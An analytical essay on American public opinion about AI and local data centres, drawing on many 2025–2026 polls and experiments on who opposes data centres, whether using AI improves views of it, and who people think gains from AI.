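In Politico's July polling, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). That 20-point gap is about the same as in Change Research's April poll, but opposition was about 20 points lower in both groups. The parties differ more on the environment. In the AP-NORC poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on it, up from half in 2025, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. Liberal Democrats account for much of this gap. In Pew's January survey, 66% of them said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, against 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats, while Republicans' answers varied little with ideology.

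Women are more opposed to data centres than men are. Gallup found that 55% of women and 43% of men were strongly against a local data centre. In Politico's January poll, 41% of women and 58% of men supported building more of them nationally.

Young people use AI most and are among its harshest critics. In October, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found a similar pattern in January, when 54% of adults under 30 said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. Pew uses a probability panel, so bogus young respondents are unlikely to have produced this result.

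In March, however, Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in total opposition to a local data centre. Older people may oppose one for reasons other than the environment, such as traffic or a change to the neighbourhood. Young people's views may also have changed since then. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds highly concerned about AI's environmental impact was level with other age groups in 2025, at 38%, but rose to 60% in July 2026, the highest of any age group. Annenberg's summer survey found opposition to a local data centre highest among adults under 30, at 70%.

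### How much people know

Many people hold these views without knowing much about data centres. In January 25% of adults had heard a lot about them, 50% a little and 25% nothing. In Politico's poll that month, about a quarter of people did not know what a data centre was or gave a wrong answer about its main function. Fifteen per cent chose descriptions such as a place where the public can play virtual-reality games, or a factory that makes phones and computers. Only 21% felt very confident in their answers. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, but only 23% think there may be one near their home, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026).

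Many people in early polls had no opinion on data centres. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 36% supported a local data centre, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. As more people formed an opinion, most of them opposed local data centres.

In Pew's January survey, the people who had heard the most about data centres were also the most negative about them. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. For quality of life nearby, the shares were 51% and 35%. People who had heard a lot were also more likely to call data centres bad for local jobs, by 26% to 16%.

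This does not prove that learning about data centres turns people against them. People who already dislike a local project have more reason to read about it, and much of the news coverage is about protests and electricity bills, so people who have heard a lot may have heard a lot of criticism. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (June 2026) reports that most Americans feel they do not know a lot about data centres, and that this adds to their unease about living near one. People tended not to favour a local data centre, however much they felt they knew.

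## Whether people who benefit from AI view it more favourably

If Nadella is right, people who benefit from AI should view it more favourably, and perhaps also the money companies spend on it. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little. In early April the shares were 48%, 24% and 3%, with 25% not sure, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026). The 6-point fall in "too much" is barely more than chance could produce. Among people who gave an opinion, that share fell from 68% to 64%.

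YouGov broke down the April answers by age, income and party, but not by AI use. Among adults under 30, 34% used AI at least daily, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 56% of the under-30s said companies were investing too much, compared with 46% of those 65 and over. Households with incomes above $100,000 use AI much more than those below $50,000, but the two groups gave nearly the same answer (50% and 51%). The widest split was between Democrats (55%) and Republicans (36%).

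Groups that use AI more are therefore no happier with the spending, although frequent users within each group could still be. The question also doesn't separate people who dislike AI from people who like it but expect investors to lose their money.

### Users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys allow a direct comparison because the centre recorded how often each person had used AI in the past month. It counted people who had not used it as non-users, those who had used it between once and "a few times" as light users, and those who had used it many times or almost every day as heavy users. The spring survey ran from 17 February to 20 March, and the summer survey, of 1,320 adults, ran from 16 June to 19 July. The centre interviewed 1,241 people in both.

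| Share of each group | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively, spring | 46% | 47% | 34% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively, summer | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect AI to affect the country positively, summer | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Oppose a data centre in their area, spring | 53% | 48% | 48% |
| Oppose a data centre in their area, summer | 64% | 60% | 60% |
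| Say the government does too little to regulate AI, summer | 71% | 70% | 63% |

In summer, non-users were 25 percentage points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to harm the country over the next ten years. The gap remained after controls for party, age and other traits. When the centre's analysts considered using AI and hearing about it together, only use was associated with a less negative outlook. Even so, as many heavy users expected harm as expected good.

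The gap grew from 12 points in spring to 25, but this is weak evidence that the views of users and non-users are diverging. Each survey included about 200 or 250 non-users, which gives the gap a margin of error of around 10 points, so the increase could be chance. People also moved between groups, and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If some of the new non-users stopped using AI because they had come to dislike it, that would have widened the gap without AI use improving anyone's opinion of it.

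Other pollsters have found gaps at least as large. In November 2025 the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 66% said better, compared with 19% of those who never used it (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026).

### Does using AI cause approval?

NORC's report suggests that use and trust reinforce each other, because 80% of daily AI users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of non-users. But people who distrust AI's answers have little reason to use it, so this gap would appear even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

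In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 22% of Americans used AI regularly and 43% had used it but didn't do so regularly. Among regular users, 39% expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely positive and 26% expected negative effects. Among occasional users, 14% expected positive effects and 51% negative ones. About 60% of people who had never used AI expected negative effects, so those who had only tried it did not have a much better opinion of it. Perhaps the people who found AI useful kept using it, in which case benefit does matter. Or perhaps people who disliked AI for other reasons tried it and gave up.

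If using AI makes people view it more favourably, national opinion should improve as use spreads. In NORC's surveys, the share of adults using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Suppose that use explains all of the difference in opinion between these groups in November. Weighting each group's November answers by its April share of adults then gives an estimate that 32% would have expected AI to make society better in April, compared with the 37% NORC found in November. The spread of AI use should therefore have added about 5 points to that share in seven months.

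NORC didn't ask the question in April, so nobody can check that figure directly. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question over a similar period. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. Something else outweighed any goodwill the new users brought.

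Party politics can shift opinion of AI a lot without any change in what people get from it. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), while overall confidence stayed at 46%. It seems unlikely that chatbots became less useful to Democrats and more useful to Republicans over the same months.

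### Experiments that give people AI to use

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, used random assignment to avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. Participants then answered questions about AI and politics.

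People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that AI benefits people like them and has more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were also no more worried about losing their jobs, although the researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people fear for their jobs and think worse of AI. Most of the ChatGPT group had found it useful, so this is fairly direct evidence that a personal benefit can improve someone's opinion of AI.

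The effects are modest next to the 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey of Americans. If the two are at all comparable despite the different countries, years and questions, half an hour with ChatGPT produced about a third of that gap. Months of use might produce a larger effect, or a smaller one, because the participants answered minutes after the tasks, when the experience was fresh, and may have guessed that the researchers were interested in whether they liked ChatGPT. The experiment could also understate the effect, because everyone in the control group already had an account, so the comparison leaves out whatever a complete newcomer would learn.

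Using ChatGPT also made people more supportive of social policy, especially the view that government should provide training for everyone who wants it, and they placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI still expect it to disrupt other people's lives, and so want the state to help those who lose out. This explanation was not one of their registered predictions, and the experiment didn't test it. If it is right, satisfied users may want AI to spread and also want the government to do more about the consequences.

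A smaller experiment suggests a limit to the effect. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with one, which reduced their fear of the chatbot and of AI in medicine but didn't change their hopes for what AI could do for society. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Britain, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

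Researchers have also tested how people respond when AI makes a decision about them. In February 2023 a team hired American workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to classify short comments. The job had two versions. One paid $3 and was described as better suited to people who see the bigger picture, and the other paid $1. The team told a random half of the workers that an algorithm had chosen their version, and told the rest that a member of staff had chosen it. All of them then did the same work. Several days later 1,502 of them answered a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. It asked whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols.

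Workers managed by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but the experience had no detectable effect on their support for AI in public policy, whether they got the better-paid job or the worse one. The experiment also varied the comments that workers read. Those who read experts' favourable predictions about AI were slightly more supportive of AI in public policy days later than those who read about fashion.

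The experiment is a stricter test than Nadella's claim requires. A $2 bonus from an algorithm is a much smaller benefit than a tool someone relies on every week, and a person could be grateful for a chatbot without wanting software to decide who gets parole. But opinion about data centres also concerns public policy, and the experiment gives reason to doubt that good experiences with AI automatically carry over to views on policy.

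Longer experiments have mostly measured how people feel about the chatbot. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to talk to an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about things like stress and relationships, and the other 60 to carry on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the chatbot group than in the other group, and the belief that AI is empathetic rose by 26 points more. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and if those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the true effects are smaller. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, whose Copilot was one of the four chatbots.

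*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a similar shift in an experiment that assigned people to talk to ChatGPT every day. Some were assigned personal topics, some were assigned impersonal ones and some could discuss whatever they liked. Their preferences moved towards AI for emotional support even when they had not chosen to use it that way. Habit can evidently make people fonder of a product, but they may still distrust the company that makes it, as many people do with their phones.

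### How far a good opinion of AI extends

The Annenberg surveys also asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life, seven in the spring and six in the summer. The table gives the share expecting a positive effect minus the share expecting a negative one, in percentage points. The last column gives the difference between heavy users and non-users. These figures are not adjusted for age, party or income, and differences of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance.

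| Area | Survey | All adults | Non-users | Heavy users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Spring | +41 | +4 | +62 | 58 |
| Education and skills | Summer | −11 | −35 | +13 | 48 |
| Government services | Spring | −7 | −28 | +12 | 40 |
| The economy | Spring | −19 | −36 | −6 | 30 |
| The environment | Summer | −33 | −46 | −25 | 21 |
| Accuracy of news online | Summer | −39 | −50 | −30 | 20 |
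| Mental health | Spring | −31 | −38 | −22 | 16 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | −50 | −57 | −42 | 15 |
| The creative arts | Spring | −21 | −24 | −12 | 12 |
| Jobs | Summer | −46 | −51 | −41 | 10 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | −24 | −26 | −20 | 6 |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | −63 | −62 | −62 | 0 |
| Competition with China | Spring | −38 | −32 | −38 | −6 |

Americans as a whole expect more good than harm from AI only in medical research. Heavy users also expect a net benefit in education and government services, two of the areas Nadella named. They are most optimistic where AI would do something for people, such as find a drug or explain a subject, and less optimistic, or not optimistic at all, where people fear AI will harm them. Heavy users are as worried about privacy as people who never use AI, and almost as pessimistic about jobs and utility bills. About 42%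 of employed heavy users feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 46% of employed non-users.

In the October ABC News poll, more people called AI good for themselves than good for society. This may be because people can learn from using a chatbot that it writes good emails, but not where their data goes or whether their employer will hire fewer people next year.

Data centres fall on the pessimistic side of this divide. Between spring and summer, opposition to a local data centre rose by 11 points among people who don't use AI and by 12 points among both light and heavy users. A difference in who answered does not explain the rise, because opposition also rose by 12.5 points among the people who took both surveys. The share of that group expecting AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. How much a person used AI in the spring did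 not predict whether they opposed a data centre in the summer.

Many people like what AI can do but don't want data centres nearby. In the spring, 72% of heavy AI users expected AI to help medical research and 48% opposed a local data centre, so at least a fifth of them must have held both views.

Use is only a rough measure of benefit. Nadella's examples were better health care, schools and public services, which could reach people who never open a chatbot, and the surveys can't show how those people would respond. The summer figures allow a generous estimate of how much the benefits people already get from using AI themselves could change opinion. If use caused all of the differences between the groups and every American became a heavy user, the share expecting AI to harm the country would fall from 39% to 29%, and opposition to local data centres would fall from 61% to 60%.

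## Why people oppose data centres

Heavy AI users oppose a local data centre almost as often as people who never use AI, so unfamiliarity with AI can't be the main reason for opposition. Researchers have offered three other explanations. People may worry about higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise. They may expect their town to get little in return. Or they may dislike AI and the companies that make it, and see a planning dispute as one of the few chances to act on that.

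One person can hold all of these views, but each calls for a different response. A developer could ease fears about electricity and water by paying for its own power supply and recycling its water. To win over people who see no benefit from a data centre, it would also have to bring jobs or tax revenue. Neither approach would do much to persuade someone who objects to AI itself.

### The reasons people give

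Gallup asked people who oppose a data centre in their area to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned resources, including 18% of all opponents who named water and 18% who named energy, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22% mentioned quality of life, 20% the cost of living, 16% pollution and 14% negative views of AI. The writer Andy Masley notes that Gallup put 13% in a separate category for specific concerns about AI, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how much the two categories overlap.

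The University of Virginia found much the same in its June 2026 survey of 3,200 adults. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future. The two groups seem to differ mainly in which effects they think about.

People raise similar points at public meetings. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used a language model to sort about 10,000 passages from 1,707 local government meetings by topic and tone. Land use, electricity, water and other utilities each came up in 25% to 40% of the meetings, jobs and taxes in 20% to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most positive about jobs. In meetings where the public did most of the talking, negative comments led positive ones by about 60 percentage points. Where only officials spoke,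 positive comments led by nearly 25 points.

But the researchers' list of topics had no entry for AI or technology companies, so they could not have found objections to either. Speakers at a planning hearing also have a reason to stick to land, water and noise, because a council can usually refuse a permit on those grounds but not because residents dislike the applicant's product.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) analysed 798 Reddit posts and their comments and grouped the arguments against data centres into four clusters. Resource use made up 42.8%, unfair or secretive siting 34.2%, political opposition 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8%. Part of the lead for resource use comes from the method, since the researchers told their model to count any post worried about water, electricity, costs or health as opposition. The high share for unfair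 or secretive siting is more informative, because that complaint is about how developers and officials behave and could persist even if a data centre cost its neighbours nothing.

For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people through YouGov in March 2026 to choose their biggest environmental concern about data centres from a list. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Because the question covered only environmental concerns, nobody could answer with jobs, AI or distrust of the developer. The list also split worries about water between two options, which together drew 39%, and "electricity use" could mean bills, blackouts or carbon emissions.

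Some respondents gave these questions little thought. About 10% of the Caltech sample supported a ban on data centres at some level of government and also supported a data centre in their own county.

When pollsters ask people to rate each concern separately, nearly every concern scores highly. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a July survey of 2,202 registered voters, conducted for an advocacy group. It found that 77% were concerned about each of higher electricity bills, taxpayer subsidies of unknown cost and deals made without public input, while 74% were concerned about heavy water use and 73% about noise. These figures are too close to show which concern matters most. Asking who is very concerned separates them better. In December 2025, 65% of Change Research's respondents were very concerned about energy prices, 55% about grid reliability and 51% about water and land.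 When Public First (2026) made people choose between considerations, resources and costs came first, and water use had the most influence on which data centre they would build.

### Electricity prices and quality of life

People's stated reasons may not be what separates opponents from supporters. Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, looked for statistical differences between the two groups in the November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans that the Salata Institute describes. He scored their answers from 0 (strong opposition to a nearby facility) to 1 (strong support), with 0.5 as neutral. Warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centres 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37. About 40% supported a local data centre and 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*.

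Sixty-six per cent of respondents thought a data centre would raise local electricity prices, and 58% thought it would increase pollution. The belief about prices may be right in some regions and wrong in others. But nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth. Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centres as they judge other large industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens.

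People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap overstates the importance of prices, because the two groups also differed in their other beliefs. Someone who expects cheaper power probably also expects jobs and a better community. Ansolabehere therefore controlled for the other beliefs with a regression. In simplified form:

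support = a + b₁ × prices + b₂ × pollution + b₃ × jobs + b₄ × growth + b₅ × quality of life

Each b is the change in support that goes with a change in one belief when the others stay the same. Suppose that b₁ is 20 points, b₅ is 60 points, and people who expect lower prices are also a third (33 percentage points) more likely to expect a better quality of life. If we compare people only by their beliefs about prices, the gap is 20 + 60 × ⅓ = 40 points. Once we compare people who agree about quality of life, it is 20. Something similar happened in the real data, where the 36-point gap fell by about half. Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as strong as any other factor, and the rest, including prices, were about as strong as one another. (Axios gives the ratio of quality of life to electricity prices as two to one.)

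Quality of life is a strong predictor of opposition partly because the phrase is so broad. The Salata Institute explains that it can cover noise, traffic, jobs, pollution and how a place looks. Asking people whether a data centre would make life in their community worse is therefore close to asking whether they oppose it, so the two answers are bound to be correlated. Including quality of life in the regression may also hide part of the effect of electricity prices. If someone thinks life will get worse because their bills will rise, the regression attributes that effect to quality of life instead of prices. The remaining effect of electricity prices, about 18 points, could therefore be an underestimate.

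The electricity estimate is also imprecise because only 8% of respondents, about 80 people, expected lower prices. That gives the original 36-point gap a margin of error of about 12 points. None of the five beliefs concerned AI or the companies building the data centres, so the regression can't show whether dislike of either matters more than prices or quality of life.

### Four facilities compared

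Researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute tested whether opposition to data centres goes beyond ordinary resistance to a large building (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*). They asked 809 American adults how they would feel if a company built a particular facility within 10 miles of their home. Each person was randomly assigned a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and considered only that facility so that they would judge it without comparing it to the others.

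The participants also rated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighbourhood, their town or city, their state and the country. They wrote down the thoughts they had while judging it, then rated how opportunistic the company behind it was, meaning whether it would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data centre. Data centres ranked lowest for expected local benefits, although people thought the country would gain almost as much from them as from nuclear plants. Data centres were the only facilities whose expected benefit grew steadily with distance from home. About a third of the people assigned to a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Among those assigned to a data centre, 15% mentioned jobs, and one in five of those doubted there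 would be many. People rated data-centre developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of company and warehouse builders as the least.

The University of Virginia concludes from these results that people weigh the pros and cons of a warehouse, a landfill or a nuclear plant, but that with data centres they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, was more cautious when she told a public radio reporter, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

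Some of the experiment's results are firmer than others. About 200 people judged each facility, so if around half of each group favour their facility, a gap of less than about 10 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. The 18-point gap in mentions of jobs is well above that. The finding that one in five doubted the jobs is less certain because it comes from about six people. Gallup's polling also supports the ranking of data centres below nuclear plants, with an 18-point gap in opposition.

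The larger difficulty is that the four facilities differ in many ways at once. The researchers chose warehouses because people associate both warehouses and data centres with large technology companies, such as Amazon and AI developers respectively. But a data centre also uses far more electricity, employs fewer people for its size, and is less familiar than a warehouse. Any of these differences could explain why people like it less. Random assignment made the groups of people similar, but it did not remove the differences between the buildings. To show that AI was the cause, the researchers would have needed to compare two buildings that differed only in their connection to AI.

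The ratings of benefits and opportunism have a different weakness. The researchers randomised the facility but not people's opinion of the company, so they can't tell whether distrust of developers causes dislike of data centres or results from it.

Some of their own results are also better explained by a lack of local benefits than by hostility to AI. Cole writes that people's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected their town to benefit, and that expecting the benefits to go elsewhere is a standard reason for NIMBYism. People also expected data centres to do the country almost as much good as nuclear power, which would be unlikely if they were mainly condemning the AI industry.

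### AI and the companies behind it

The public affairs firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels in May 2026 for *Behind the Backlash* (2026). Thirty-eight per cent would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose one. The most common reasons for opposition included higher energy bills (67%) and the belief that the gains from AI will go mainly to corporations (59%), while about half were concerned about the local environment, according to Bove.

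Milltown concluded that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did. According to Milltown's report, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects*, broader concerns about "AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness" drive opposition. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Bove that people see data centres as the embodiment of AI and think that stopping them is a way to stop AI.

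Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data centre near their home. Bove's headline gives 8% as the share who live near one, which is almost certainly wrong because many people live near one without knowing it.

Pew, too, found that living near a data centre makes little difference to people's views. But distance from an existing data centre is a poor measure of fear of local costs, because most disputes are about proposed ones. Someone 100 miles from the nearest data centre can still worry that a proposed one would raise their bills, the concern Milltown's respondents chose most often. Milltown, which sells help with public opinion, also advises leading AI developers, so it has an interest in finding that their problem is one of public opinion.

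Masley attributes the rise in opposition to data centres mainly to years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them misleading, rather than to a wish to punish technology companies. If people wanted to punish the companies, he argues, they should dislike them and their other buildings too. But only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, although the figure for Meta is 22%. Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular kinds of building. Views of AI have also changed too little to explain such a fast rise in opposition, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found the same divergence between views of AI and of data centres in 2026.

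Masley says his argument is speculative and its conclusion convenient for him, because he often writes about exaggerated claims against data centres. He also worries about dangerous AI, which gave him a reason to hope for the opposite conclusion. The weakest part of his argument is its appeal to the companies' popularity. People may like Google for its useful search engine and still not believe its promises about a town's water. The opportunism ratings in the Virginia experiment suggest that people distinguish between products and conduct, and a focus group suggests the same. In *What's in It for Me?*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sagatelova and Becker (2026) found that 100 swing voters were motivated less by feelings about AI than by distrust of large corporations and government. However, the participants had watched a clip of the commentator Tucker Carlson challenging a data-centre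 investor, which may have made them more distrustful.

ITIF's August poll comes closer to separating people's views on AI from their views on data centre buildings. It asked whether people wanted more of several things built in America, including office space for a new AI laboratory, which needs little water or power. The table shows net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

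| Build more of this in America? | Net support |
|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | +18 |
| Data centres for storing government data | +11 |
| Office space for an AI laboratory | +5 |
| Data centres for training AI models | −2 |

Net support is 7 points lower for an AI data centre than for an AI office, and 20 points lower for a data centre that trains AI than for one that runs everyday online services. This is reasonable evidence that dislike of AI affects people's views when they think about the country as a whole, although the office may have been more popular because it was for "an American tech company". When the poll asked about a new data centre of unstated purpose in the respondent's community, net support was −20, 18 points lower than for AI data centres somewhere in America. Location therefore seems to matter about as much as AI does,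 though the two questions differ in more than location.

Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, which ran the poll, concluded that developers are "not up against ordinary local resistance to a large building". That is too strong, because data centres were much less popular when respondents were asked about having them in their own community.

Other evidence that AI is to blame is weaker than it looks. Davis reports in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* that Republican support fell from 49% to 24% when the pollster Echelon Insights specified AI. But Echelon first asked whether people would support a local data centre, and then whether learning that it trained AI models would make them more or less likely to support it. The 24% appears to be the share who said more likely. Someone who supported the data centre regardless of its use would count only in the first figure.

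In June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, found that 57% of likely voters would keep out a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, against 38% if it came with safety guardrails. The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) interprets this as a sign that voters care more about the rules than the building. The drop suggests that worries about AI add to opposition. But people usually prefer a regulated project to an unregulated one, so a promise to enforce water rules might have reduced opposition as much.

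### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers asked their questions, and especially from what they left respondents no way to say.

| Source | What respondents did | Leading result | What the method could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Gave reasons in their own words | Use of resources | Reasons people don't recognise or admit |
| ARI | Rated six concerns one by one | All between 73% and 77% | Which concern matters most |
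| Clark and colleagues | Chose one environmental concern | Electricity use | Anything that is not environmental |
| Salata Institute | Predicted five local effects | Quality of life | Views of AI and its makers |
| Milltown Partners | Gave their views of AI, technology companies and data centres | AI, Big Tech and fairness | Whether those views cause opposition |
| Cole | Judged one of four facilities | Few local benefits, untrustworthy developers | Which difference between the buildings mattered |

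The methods also measure different things. Asking people for their reasons shows what they have in mind, while a regression like Ansolabehere's shows what distinguishes supporters from opponents, so it can miss a worry that nearly everyone shares. If every American thought that data centres raised bills, that belief could not explain why only some people oppose data centres, but it could still explain why overall support is low.

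The timing of the studies is also relevant, because a concern that was minor for early opponents may matter more to people who became opponents later. Ansolabehere's survey took place in November 2025, when supporters still outnumbered opponents in his sample. The Virginia researchers published their experiment a year later, after opinion had turned against data centres.

The best-supported account of what opponents are thinking about is that they fear local harms. A lack of benefits better explains why people prefer warehouses, which also bring traffic and noise. Dislike of AI probably adds to opposition, but nobody has yet measured how much among people who agree about the harms and benefits.

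### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Heering and Voeten's *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports a conjoint experiment in Germany, which described hypothetical data centres and varied several features at random to estimate the effect of each separately. Germans strongly preferred data centres run by German or European companies to those run by American or Chinese ones. The effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Ownership can therefore affect support separately from what a data centre costs its neighbours. But Germans may have been thinking about dependence on foreign powers, which would not give Americans a reason to oppose a data centre run by Microsoft.

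An American version could describe one building of a fixed size within 10 miles of the respondent's home and randomly assign one of two versions of each remaining feature.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Local costs | Household bills rise by $10 a month and cooling uses the town's water | The owner pays for its own power supply and recycles its water |
| Local benefits | 30 permanent jobs and no extra tax revenue | 300 permanent jobs and a $300 yearly cut in each household's property tax |
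| Purpose | Training AI models | Online banking and hospital records |
| Owner | A large technology company | A company from the region |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 descriptions. With 3,200 respondents, about 1,600 would see each version of each feature, so the margin of error for the effect of any one feature would be about 3.5 points, versus about 10 points for comparing two facilities in the Virginia experiment. If costs drive opposition, the first row should make the most difference, whatever the building is for. If missing benefits drive it, the second row should make the most difference. If people are judging AI or its makers, support should fall when the purpose is AI or the owner is a technology company, even though the bills, water and jobs are the same.

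The researchers could also check whether the explanations depend on each other. For example, a promise to pay for the power supply might reassure people only if it comes from a regional company rather than a technology giant. Testing this would require comparing four groups of 800 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

The description would have to state the building's size and its power and water use, because people who hear "AI" may reasonably imagine a larger building. The researchers should then ask respondents what they expect to happen to their bills. Some people might expect higher bills from the AI version even after reading that the owner will pay for the power. In that case, dislike of AI would be making them more afraid of local costs, but a survey that asked for their reasons would record only their concern about bills.

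## Who people think will gain from AI

Many opponents of data centres suspect that the gains from AI will go mainly to corporations, and most Americans doubt that those gains will reach everyone. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Eight per cent of adults answered very likely, 28% somewhat likely and 64% slightly or very unlikely. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought it unlikely, though Democrats (48%) chose "very unlikely" more often than Republicans (31%). Adults under 30 were the most hopeful, but only 45% of them thought it likely.

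Almost any technology leaves someone worse off, so asking who will gain from AI is more informative than asking whether everyone will. The Harris Poll asked 1,000 adults who benefits in April 2026 for Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2026). Seventy-two per cent said AI benefits shareholders, 42% said communities and 32% said workers. The sample was unusually favourable towards AI, with 70% expecting it to be a net positive for society within five years. At least 38% therefore expected AI to be good for society but did not say that it benefits workers.

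Workers are more pessimistic. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 adults in the workforce in June for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). Of these, 51% thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit. Groundwork is a progressive group that campaigns on inequality, but it is reasonable to guess that shareholders will gain most, because the richest tenth of households hold most of the shares that households own.

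These answers are mostly forecasts, but Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about effects so far. Of 1,690 adults, 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their personal finances, 25% said the companies had made their finances worse, and 12% said better.

Political and business leaders often promise that the gains from AI will be shared, and most people don't believe them. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, asked 2,716 people about two such promises. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, found that 36% trusted leaders in government and the technology industry when they say AI "will create economic productivity that benefits everyone", and 56% distrusted them, a net trust of −20. Net trust was −41 for the promise that AI will not cause widespread job losses. In YouGov's poll, which didn't mention leaders,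 36% also thought shared gains were at least somewhat likely, so people seem to doubt the promise itself, whoever makes it.

### Support for sharing the gains

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. An independent commission would manage the shares in a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,000 for each American resident, and an annual payout of 4% would give each about $820.

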